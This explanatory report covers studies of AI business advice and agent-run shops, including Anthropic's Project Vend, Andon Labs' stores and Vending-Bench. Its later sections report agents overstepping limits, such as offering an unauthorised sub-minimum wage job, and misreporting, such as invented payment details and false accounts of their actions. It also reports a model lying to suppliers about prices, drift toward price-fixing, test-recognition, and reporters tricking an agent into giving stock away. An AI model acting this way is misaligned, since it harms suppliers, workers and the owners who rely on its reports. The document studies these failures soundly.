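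Most of that change came from the order of the options. Reversing it made the fashionable answer 19% less likely. Suppose ChatGPT recommends sharing a van in 80 of 100 answers with the original order and in 61 with the order reversed. The bakery is the same in both cases, so the 19 lost recommendations weren't based on its situation. The average of the two, about 70, is a fairer estimate of ChatGPT's preference than 80.

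The original order therefore made ChatGPT's preferences on these five choices look stronger than they were. It had almost no effect on the preferences for differentiation and augmentation, so those are the best-supported results in the study.

The other set of trials varied the type of company ChatGPT advised, such as multinationals, tech startups, banks, healthcare organisations and nonprofits, and the detail in its description, from only the industry to a full account. Adding context changed the share of fashionable answers by 11% on average, again in both directions. Detailed descriptions weakened ChatGPT's preferences but did not overturn them.

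The article gives all these effects as percentages, without specifying whether they are percentage points. Taken literally, a change of "11% from baseline" would reduce a 90% preference to about 80%, while a change of 11 percentage points would reduce it to 79%. The difference matters more for weak preferences. A 60% preference would fall to about 53% on the literal reading, so ChatGPT would still usually choose the fashionable option, but to 49% if the article means percentage points.

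### Advice that ignores the company

The prompt described the company's situation, just as the bakery owner's request mentioned the full oven, but this barely changed the advice. This kind of omission is harder to notice than advice that breaks a stated limit, because an answer can mention the company in every paragraph. Romasanta and colleagues warn that a model can "sound highly tailored to your situation" and still recommend the same few trends.

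Suppose a bakery sells 20,000 plain rolls a day to a supermarket that would change supplier to save a penny a roll. Cutting the cost of each roll by 2p would save the bakery £400 a day. A chatbot might instead advise the owner to "build on the supermarket partnership with a signature heritage roll". This advice ignores that the supermarket chooses on price, even though it sounds specific to the bakery.

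However, a small average change doesn't prove that ChatGPT ignored the descriptions. If only one of nine companies should compete on price, a perfect adviser would recommend low prices to that company and differentiation to the other eight. Compared with recommending differentiation to all nine, its answers would change by 11 percentage points on average, about as much as ChatGPT's did.

A tester can't tell a perfect adviser from an inattentive one without knowing which companies' answers should have changed. Romasanta and colleagues' results are good evidence that ChatGPT's advice varied little, but they can't show how often it was wrong, because the researchers didn't define a correct answer for each company.

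### Why a model might follow fashion

Romasanta and colleagues blame the training text. Articles, popular books and social media posts about business praise differentiation and collaboration, and associate commoditisation and hierarchy with the past. A model trained to predict likely words picks up these associations. The researchers point out that Michael Porter, whose work is a foundation of strategy theory, considered low costs a sound basis for competing, and that Walmart and Costco grew very large that way. But people write far more posts about finding a unique selling point than about running an efficient supply chain.

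*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) describes how a common opinion can become the answer a model gives almost every time. If 90% of the training text named Shakespeare as the author of *Hamlet* and 10% named Marlowe, a model would almost always answer Shakespeare, because the software that picks each word tends to discard unlikely ones. Similarly, a moderate preference for differentiation among business writers could become a very strong preference in a model's advice.

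This explanation is plausible, but Romasanta and colleagues didn't test it by changing what a model was trained on. Post-training could also be responsible. Developers reward answers that people find helpful and considerate, which might make a model reluctant to recommend replacing workers with machines, regardless of what the business press recommends. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a theoretical reply, also traces the advice to ideas in the training text. No independent replication of Romasanta and colleagues' study seems to have appeared.

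The wording of the choices may matter too. The article describes differentiation as investing in "unique value propositions" and commoditisation as accepting "price-taker status", which few managers would choose. Companies also generally try to avoid commoditisation, which usually means that competing products have become interchangeable. Walmart's managers would be more likely to say that they keep prices low. If ChatGPT recommended "low prices" much more often than "commoditisation" to the same company, that would suggest that the word affected its answers.

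### Recommending both options

When the researchers let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended both options, such as differentiation and low costs. They call this the "hybrid trap". Strategy scholars have long warned that a company that tries both can end up "stuck in the middle", because the two strategies need different skills and equipment.

The warning applies to a bakery whose only oven is already in full use. The bakery has no oven time for the extra loaves in a plan to make cheap loaves for cafés as well as expensive tarts for the counter, even though the plan sounds balanced. A larger company could make both in separate factories.

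The warning applies less to some of the other choices. Most companies need both profit now and investment for later, and many improve their existing products while they develop new ones. Romasanta and colleagues themselves suggest that the models may have disagreed about exploration and exploitation because of "ambidexterity", the idea that a company should be able to do both. An adviser who refused to choose between those two might be giving good advice.

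Forcing a choice also removes much of what a consultant does. A consultant could ask how the supermarket picks its suppliers before recommending anything, whereas the models had to choose based only on the description. But forced choices are easy to count, and they rule out vague compromises that could obscure a model's preference.

### What a better test would need

Human consultants might give the same fashionable advice. Rogelberg discusses the study alongside *The Big Con*, a book in which the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that consultants often sell only an "impression of value", and suggests that AI advice may be "an old problem in a new medium". Romasanta and colleagues compare ChatGPT to a junior consultant, but they didn't ask any consultants the same questions. An owner deciding whom to ask needs that comparison, because hiring a consultant wouldn't help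 if consultants also recommended a heritage roll to the supermarket's supplier.

A better test would use pairs of companies that differ in one decisive fact, as the paired tests of hidden constraints do. For example, one bakery's buyer would choose on price and the other's on taste. Experts would agree on the right strategy for each company before testing began. The testers would describe both options in equally attractive words, present them in both orders and give the same cases to human consultants. They would also let some models ask questions first, to see whether that improves their advice.

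Experts won't agree on every company, and they may favor the same fashionable ideas that the test is meant to detect. Testers can score results instead of relying on experts' opinions, as two other studies from 2026 do.

### A simulated company

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models play Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player runs a company that earns about 80% of its revenue from an established technology and 20% from a new one, and divides a research budget between them over eight periods. The score combines total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue at the end. The researchers disguised the names so that models couldn't rely on training data about the exercise.

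OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, scored highest. It and several other models of that period beat the average of 249 MBA students who had played before. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all released later, scored below that average. Allen and McDonald partly attribute this to a bias towards the established business. The newer models earned high profits from it but invested too little in future growth.

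That is nearly the opposite of trendslop. In the either-or questions, the models favoured the long term and ChatGPT preferred exploration, but GPT-5 concentrated on the existing business when it had a budget to spend. The two studies used different prompts and may have used different versions of the model, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a model's answer to a general question about strategy may be a poor guide to how it would run a company.

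The simulation's score rewards growth in the new technology, so an owner who wanted as much cash as possible before retiring might prefer GPT-5's results. The simulation also tests only one scenario, and the newer models might do better in one where the new technology fails.

### Predicting which ventures would raise money

Models did much better at forecasting. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had models predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended and were still collecting money, so no model could have read the results. The models compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, so a preference for whichever project came first would tend to cancel out.

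The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs in the right order. The best human forecaster managed about 60%, and guessing would average 50%. The human forecasters were 346 managers and three investors with MBAs. Combined human and model forecasts were no more accurate than the best model alone.

These results are strong evidence that models can judge business prospects. They are less relevant to the choice between differentiation and low prices, because the models predicted which of several ventures would raise the most money, not what any of them should do. Relying on what is popular could even help with those predictions, since a crowdfunding project succeeds by appealing to many people. But it could lead to bad advice for the bakery that supplies the supermarket, because the bakery has only one buyer to please.

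Asking several models and combining their answers is a partial remedy at best. In Doshi, Bell and colleagues' *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (2025), language models ranked 60 business models in each of two studies. Individual judgements were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble those of human experts. Combining answers can reduce random variation and order effects, but it can't remove a preference that all the models share, such as their preference for differentiation. Csaszar and colleagues also point out that models and experts may have the same biases, so agreement between them doesn't prove that the rankings are accurate.

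### Which strategic questions suit a model

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, an essay introducing a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, divides strategic questions into four levels by the causal reasoning they require. The table adds a bakery example for each level.

| Question | Bakery example | What the model can do | What the owner decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen if this continues? | How many tarts will sell on Saturday? | Forecast sales | How many to bake |
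| What happens if we do this? | Would a 10% discount raise profit? | Estimate the effect | Whether the assumptions and trade-offs are acceptable |
| What if we did something new to us? | Would a subscription, which works for some cafés, work for bread? | Find similar cases | Whether those cases are similar enough |
| What would make a new kind of business possible? | Could the bakery sell fresh bread without a shop? | Combine ideas and test assumptions | Whether to commit money to it |

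Even the discount question can mislead, because customers who use coupons may buy more than others, but some of them would have bought anyway. In the essay's example of the delivery company DoorDash, an analysis that separates these customers from those whose behaviour coupons change would support offering coupons only to the second group.

McBride similarly considers models reliable for summarising known information, applying standard frameworks and suggesting simple ideas, but ranks judgement under uncertainty among the harder tasks for them. The Kickstarter results suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for forecasts that can draw on many similar cases. McBride's concern fits the supermarket's supplier better, because its best strategy depends on one buyer's habits, which no training text describes.

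*Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that companies will hand decisions to AI where they can measure its performance rather than where the reasoning is deepest. The bakery's owner can check a forecast of tart sales by Saturday evening and stop using the model if its forecasts keep being wrong, but a decision to compete on price could take years to judge. By that standard, the owner has much more reason to trust a model with the baking schedule than with the choice of strategy.

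### Safeguards for strategic advice

Romasanta and colleagues recommend using models to widen the range of options and leaving the choice to people. They suggest several ways to do this, but their trials tested only the first three measures in this table.

| Safeguard | Result in the ChatGPT trials |
|---|---|
| Assign a role, promise a reward or ask for pros and cons | Almost no effect on differentiation and augmentation |
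| Describe the company in detail | Preferences weakened but remained |
| Reverse the order of the options | Fashionable answers fell by 19% on the choices that order affected |
| Ask for the strongest case for the unfashionable option | No trial |
| Ask about each option separately | No trial |
| Ask for companies that succeeded or failed with each option | No trial |
| Treat advice to do both as a warning sign | No trial |
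| Record the model's version and its answers | No trial |

Reversing the order of the options helps check the advice but doesn't correct it. If the recommendation changes, the owner knows that it has no firm basis. A recommendation that stays the same may still reflect business fashion, since ChatGPT's preference for differentiation hardly changed with the order.

Romasanta and colleagues suggest this prompt for getting an argument against the fashionable strategy: "Make the strongest possible case for a commoditization strategy here." For the supermarket's supplier, one argument might be that the buyer would switch suppliers over a penny's difference in price, which the owner can confirm from past negotiations. But a model told to argue for an option will do so even if the option is bad. The owner should also ask for an equally strong case for differentiation, then compare the facts behind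 each case rather than how persuasive it sounds.

Asking about each option in a separate conversation removes the order effect and prevents the model from blending the two. But the owner then has to compare the options, and the model may praise both equally. It would help to ask each time what the option would cost, what would have to be true for it to work, and what result would show that it was failing.

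A model's examples of other companies need checking. A model asked for three firms that succeeded with low prices may invent one or misdescribe a real one, as probably happened with KPMG's case studies. Even accurate examples can mislead, because people write more about companies that survived than about those that failed with the same strategy.

An owner could save a few standard questions, ask them again after each update, and keep a record of the answers. This takes little effort and makes it easier to notice when a new version gives different advice. The gap between o3-mini and the later GPT-5 in Allen and McDonald's simulation suggests that such changes can be large.

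## A language model put in charge of a small shop

The strategy studies ended once a model made its recommendation. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop with real goods and money. The model invented a payment account, sold stock for less than it cost, abandoned its own pricing plan, and agreed to a deal that a colleague said was illegal.

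### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from June 2025, covers the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic nicknamed the model Claudius.

Claudius's instructions told it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also gave a starting sum, which the published version replaces with a placeholder. The model could stock more than snacks and drinks, and it decided what to sell, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers.

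Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk with its customers, who were Anthropic staff, on the workplace messaging service Slack. It ordered goods by email and paid Andon Labs an hourly fee to restock the fridge. The emails were simulated, and Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling the model. Claudius kept notes on information such as its cash balance because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

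### Selling metal cubes at a loss

Claudius did some of the work well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, started a pre-order service after a customer suggested it, and refused orders for harmful items.

Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app. In the clearest hallucination, Claudius for a time told them to send the money to an account it had made up. A human owner would have spotted the mistake immediately, since people know their own payment details.

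The most expensive mistake began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without researching the cost, then sold the cubes at a loss. A large purchase of the cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Any shop that has to make a profit has a hidden constraint that its prices should cover its costs.

Customers also talked Claudius into discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. If the shop bought a snack for $2 and priced it at $2.50, the discount would bring the price down to $1.88, or 12 cents below cost. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

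Claudius missed easy profits too. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and kept charging for it after a customer pointed this out.

At the end of March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address, and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering products. Anthropic couldn't determine what triggered this.

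The shop lost money over the month. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business, but blamed much of the failure on poor tools and on training that makes Claude agree with people too readily.

### New models, new tools and a manager

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, describes how the shop improved after a series of changes. The company replaced the original model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later with Sonnet 4.5. It also added software for tracking customers and orders, and made the inventory system always show what Claudius had paid for each item. Two AI agents joined Claudius. Seymour Cash, the "CEO", set targets and approved financial decisions, and Clothius designed and sold custom merchandise.

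| Change | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
| Checking price and delivery time before giving a quote | Among the most effective changes |
| Better product research tools | Helped a lot with those checks |
| Better prompts | Helped to curb unwise discounts |
| A separate agent for merchandise | Successful, partly because the roles were clearly divided |
| Newer models, customer records and visible purchase costs | Part of the overall improvement, with no separate estimate |
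| A supervising agent | Not much help, and possibly a hindrance |

Weeks with a loss became rare as the second phase went on, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic charts the profits over time but doesn't state a total in the text.

The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, shows why a single measure can mislead. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and those cost the shop the entire sale. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them.

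It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. It could also get simple sums wrong. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

Nobody can tell how much each change contributed, because several happened at once and Anthropic kept adjusting the system. The staff who shopped there also grew tired of pressing for discounts, and tungsten cubes became easier to sell at a profit because Andon Labs bought a laser machine and began engraving them itself. To isolate the effect of the price check, Anthropic would have had to run two otherwise identical shops, one with the check and one without.

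### How a required check works

In the first phase, Claudius named a price when a customer asked for a product. In the second, its prompt required it to look up the price and delivery time before replying. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic's explanation is that procedures give a business a kind of memory, so each new decision doesn't depend on someone remembering the last mistake.

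This seems to conflict with the car wash research, where telling models to list the necessary conditions didn't reliably help. One likely difference is that the shop's procedure made Claudius fetch specific facts it didn't have, while the car wash instruction only made models think about facts they already had. No experiment has compared the two kinds of instruction directly.

Suppose a café asks the bakery for 200 custard tarts by Friday. A chatbot that answers straight away might suggest £1 a tart, because that sounds like a reasonable wholesale price. A required check would make it first look up the cost of ingredients (£120) and a refrigerated van (£140), and see when the oven is free. At £1 each, the order brings in £200 and loses £60 before wages. If the oven has no free time, the bakery shouldn't quote at all.

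How reliable a procedure is depends on what enforces it. Claudius's price check was an instruction, which the model could ignore just as it had abandoned its own plan to stop discounts. Anthropic never gave Claudius access to a payment system, so a person had to approve each purchase, even if a customer had persuaded the model to make it. The bakery could set a similar limit with an order form that produces a quote only when the cost field is filled in.

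A required check also covers only the problems its author thought of. Looking up a supplier's price doesn't reveal whether the sale is legal.

### An onion contract and a $10 wage

In the second phase, an engineer asked Claudius to agree to a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash approved and drafted the terms. The engineer would buy 400 pounds elsewhere in January. If the onions cost more than 65 cents a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the difference to the shop.

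Another employee then told the models about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that, according to Anthropic, bans contracts of this kind. Seymour Cash apologised and cancelled the deal. The models had missed a rule that few shopkeepers would know, and the request contained no clue that a special law covers onions.

The law is narrower than Anthropic's summary. It bans onion futures made on an exchange or under an exchange's rules, so it may not cover a private agreement between a shop and one customer. But Seymour Cash's version was a bet on the price of onions, without any sale, and federal law also restricts many private contracts of that kind. A lawyer would have had to look into both points. Seymour Cash seems to have approved the deal and then dropped it once someone objected, without checking the law either time.

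The contract was also bad business. Seymour Cash chose 65 cents because it was the middle of one supplier's price range, so the shop could expect to gain nothing. If the price had been 80 cents, the top of that range, the shop would have owed the engineer $60.

Claudius broke a much better-known rule when it offered an employee less than the minimum wage. The employee had reported that people were taking items without paying, and Claudius offered them $10 an hour to act as its security officer. California's minimum wage was $16.50 in 2025. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone. After a colleague pointed out both problems, it replied that the CEO would have had to approve the offer anyway.

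The models had to notice that a legal rule might apply while they were dealing with vegetables and shoplifting, whereas tests of legal knowledge ask about a rule directly. In both cases, a person noticed before the models did.

Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to trick the agent running the shop, using the set-ups from both phases. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that the reporters got it to give away its entire stock, and that it went bankrupt.

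### A boutique and a café

Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, held interviews and hired staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders, including for candles. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely.

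By September they looked right. Slashdot, summarising a visit by the news site SFGate, described a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

Luna also had trouble with its own records. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists false statements about what Luna had done in the shop, but it is an AI-generated summary and therefore weak evidence.

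Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff explained this, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and the staff replied that they would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona also bought 22.5 kg of tinned ones, even though the tomatoes were meant for fresh sandwiches.

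PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the café's first weeks. Both businesses also bring Andon Labs publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop beyond marketing. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers itself and guarantees their pay. This limits the harm to them.

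### A year with a simulated vending machine

Real shops are slow to test and hard to compare, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, paying a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

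The table shows selected scores from late 2026. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November.

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
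| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 early in the year, so the best score has roughly doubled. Carbon's lead over Astra is smaller than the ±$1,074 that Andon Labs lists for Astra's average, so their order could easily change. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly four times Carbon's result, but no person has achieved that score in a published test.

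Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, although it leads the AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge. It recognised the simulation, recalled details of the paper describing it, and suspected that customer complaints and a supplier's closure were part of the test, which does include such events. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly, paying about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes the low score only partly to the model's caution. Some of that caution might disappear in a real shop, so the score may understate what the model could do there.

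A model can also reach a high balance by being dishonest. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a can of soda when it was paying $1.35. The new supplier matched the invented price. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. All three models in that round lied to suppliers.

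Knowing a law doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, in a version of the simulation with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

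### From running a shop to advising an owner

Running a shop produces a result in dollars, which tests of advice usually lack. The shop lost real money on the tungsten cubes, so no judge had to decide whether the pricing was sensible. But a model running a shop acts on its own mistakes, whereas an owner can reject bad advice. The bakery's owner, for example, would never send customers to a made-up payment account or order eggs for a kitchen that can't cook them.

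The onion contract is different because most owners wouldn't know the law any better than the model did. Both legal problems in Project Vend were discovered because a colleague happened to know the rule. Any mistake that nobody recognised would be missing from Anthropic's reports, and an owner working alone has fewer people who might notice one.

Anthropic's staff spent months trying to trick Claudius, so its record probably overstates how often a model would give in to ordinary customers. Few owners try to trick a chatbot, but they can pressure it without meaning to. An owner who has already decided to sell to cafés, and keeps asking a chatbot how to make the plan work, may find that it agrees as easily as Claudius did when staff asked for discounts.

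Some of the failures depend on how long the model has been working. Claudius and Luna lost track of their own decisions over weeks. This matters less to an owner asking a single question about pricing than to one who uses a chatbot as a standing adviser and assumes it remembers what they agreed last month.

Project Vend can't show whether Claudius did worse than an inexperienced human shopkeeper would have, because no person ran the office fridge under the same conditions. It also doesn't give an error rate for advice. Its most useful finding for an owner is that Claudius's quotes became more realistic once it had to look up the cost and delivery time before quoting. An owner who wants a price from a chatbot can apply this by including the supplier's current quote and the delivery date in the question.

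The problem of invented supplier prices applies more directly to business advice. An owner who asks a model to write a tough email to the flour supplier may get a draft that mentions a cheaper offer from another supplier. The owner knows whether that offer exists, and should delete the sentence if it doesn't.

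## What consultants and entrepreneurs did with the advice

Two field experiments from 2023 tested what people do when they can accept or reject a model's advice. One gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to management consultants, and the other gave it to small-business owners in Kenya. GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so its error rates are out of date. The experiments still matter because they measured what people did with the advice, while most newer tests measure only the model.

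### A strategy case with the answer in the interview notes

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large strategy firm. A first draft of the journal article came out in September 2023.

About half of the consultants worked on a case about an invented company. They received a financial spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had to tell the chief executive which brand had the most growth potential. The researchers and senior BCG staff designed the case to be difficult for GPT-4. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed what the figures meant. Someone who just pasted everything into GPT-4 would get the wrong brand.

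A bakery could face a similar problem. Suppose its accounts show that cake sales grew by 40% last year and bread sales by 5%, so cakes look like the product to invest in. But in an interview, the counter assistant mentions that nearly all the new cake orders came from one wedding planner, who has since moved away.

Every consultant first did a similar case without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups for the main case. One group had no AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 along with videos and documents on how to use it well. The consultants had a reason to try because their performance could affect their bonuses.

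| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average mark for coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Across the two groups with GPT-4, 65% of the consultants chose the right brand, 19 percentage points fewer than in the group without it. (This appears in the paper's abstract as "19% less likely", but the relative fall is about 23%.) All three groups had the same documents, and nobody had to use GPT-4's answer.

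Most consultants with GPT-4 still got the case right, so human judgement did protect them to some extent. But they got it right less often than consultants who worked without GPT-4.

The training seems to have made things worse. McGlauflin (2023) reports BCG's explanation that people became overconfident after about half an hour of instruction. The shorter working time fits that explanation. The gap between the two GPT-4 groups could still be due to chance, since it is statistically significant only by a lenient test, but the results make it very unlikely that this training helped.

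### Wrong answers that read well

Business students and other BCG consultants gave the coherence marks, judging how clear and persuasive each recommendation was without knowing which brand was right. Consultants who used GPT-4 got higher marks whether or not their recommendation was correct.

Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, recommendations written without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10, and using GPT-4 added about 1.4 to 1.8 points. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 therefore scored around 7, compared with 6.0 for right ones written without it. A manager who read only the recommendations would often have preferred the wrong one, and would have had to check the interview notes to catch the error.

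The other half of the consultants developed a shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as listing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. GPT-4 raised their average quality mark by 30%, or 34% with training. It also raised the share of tasks they completed from 82% to over 90%, and they reached the last task about a quarter sooner. Consultants who had done worse on the first exercise gained the most.

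These tasks had no right answer, so the result depends on the graders, and the brand case shows that graders can reward a wrong recommendation for being well written. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that such marks may be biased, so they asked design students with footwear experience to mark the work again. The gain shrank to between 12% and 14% when these students rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, but it was slightly larger than the original when they marked all 18 tasks. The improvement looks real, although nobody made the shoes or tried to sell them.

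The 19-point fall comes from a single case that the researchers chose for its difficulty, so it isn't an estimate of how often AI harms consultants' work. The participants were also early in their careers, and more experienced managers might have checked the notes more carefully. Still, the trial shows that people can do worse with a model's help on a task they are good at, even when they have the evidence against the model's answer.

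### A business adviser on WhatsApp

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured whether a business earned more, which the BCG trial couldn't do. They recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements. The businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés, and the typical owner was 26 and had been trading for a year.

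The researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and instructed it to advise Kenyan businesses with limited resources, avoid costly solutions and give three to five practical suggestions per question. The other 318 owners received links to standard business guides, which served as a placebo because earlier research had found that such guides almost never change results. Both groups reported their revenue and profit three times before the trial and up to four times in the two months after it began.

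On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. A small gain or loss is possible, but the result rules out average gains as large as the 0.4 standard deviations seen in some experiments on writing and other office tasks.

The average hid a difference between stronger and weaker businesses. The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses were performing above the median before the trial with those below it. In the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, the weaker half did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, and the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The loss is better established than the gain, because if the assistant had no effect, a loss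 this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time and a gain this large about 7% of the time.

A warning didn't prevent the losses. According to the trial's appendix, when the researchers introduced the assistant, they told owners that it might give incorrect or unhelpful advice and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to follow. New York's chatbot, by contrast, carried its warning in a small note.

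### Similar advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues used the full text of every conversation to check whether the weaker owners had asked worse questions or received worse answers. They found no sign of either. Owners in the weaker and stronger halves asked about similar topics and got similar suggestions. A program trained to predict an owner's half from their questions did no better than chance.

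The difference was in what owners did next. They described recent changes to their businesses in the surveys, and the researchers searched these descriptions for certain kinds of words.

| | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Average messages sent to the assistant | 18.7 | 15.5 |
| Average suggestions received | 22.3 | 26.7 |
| Mentioned discounts or advertising, without the assistant | 41% | 55% |
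| Mentioned discounts or advertising, with the assistant | 53% | 50% |
| Increase in owners crediting an AI assistant | 2 points | 10 points |

With the assistant, weaker owners were about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising. Stronger owners more often described changes specific to their own business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of an internet café owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash owner who introduced a popular detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

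Discounts are easy to suggest but often expensive. Suppose a loaf costs the bakery £1.60 to make and sells for £2, which leaves 40p. A 10% discount cuts that to 20p, so the bakery has to sell twice as many loaves to earn the same amount, which it can't do if its oven is already full.

However, the table also shows a weakness in this explanation. Among owners with the assistant, the stronger half mentioned discounts or advertising almost as often as the weaker half, and among owners without it, the stronger half mentioned them more often. So discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business. They may have suited the stronger businesses better, or the stronger owners may have used them more skilfully, and word counts can't show which. The researchers also didn't assign owners to follow particular suggestions. The trial is good evidence that the assistant hurt the weaker half, but only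 suggestive evidence that discounts and advertising were the reason.

### Two conversations about food

Two published conversations show how owners can get different value from the same assistant. A milk seller from the weaker half wrote that the supplier had raised its price, and that customers had left when the seller raised prices too. The assistant suggested, among other things, flexible pricing. When the seller asked for details, it proposed bulk discounts and occasional "buy one get one free" offers.

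This offer doubles the milk needed for each sale, just after milk has become more expensive. The assistant never asked what the seller paid per litre. Claudius made the same mistake with the tungsten cubes. The conversation doesn't show whether the seller tried the offer, but the seller did try adding yoghurt and later reported that it hadn't worked.

One entrepreneur in the stronger half, who owned a fast-food stall, asked how to beat the stalls nearby. The assistant first suggested differentiating the menu, which was also the strategy the models chose most often in the either-or tests. The owner objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that the customers had low or middle incomes. The assistant then suggested distinctive dishes made from cheap local ingredients, and a loyalty scheme using paper punch cards.

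The stall owner stated a previously hidden constraint, and the advice improved. These are only two conversations, though. The averages are no evidence that stronger owners generally wrote more, since both halves used about 14 words per question.

### Why weaker consultants gained and weaker owners lost

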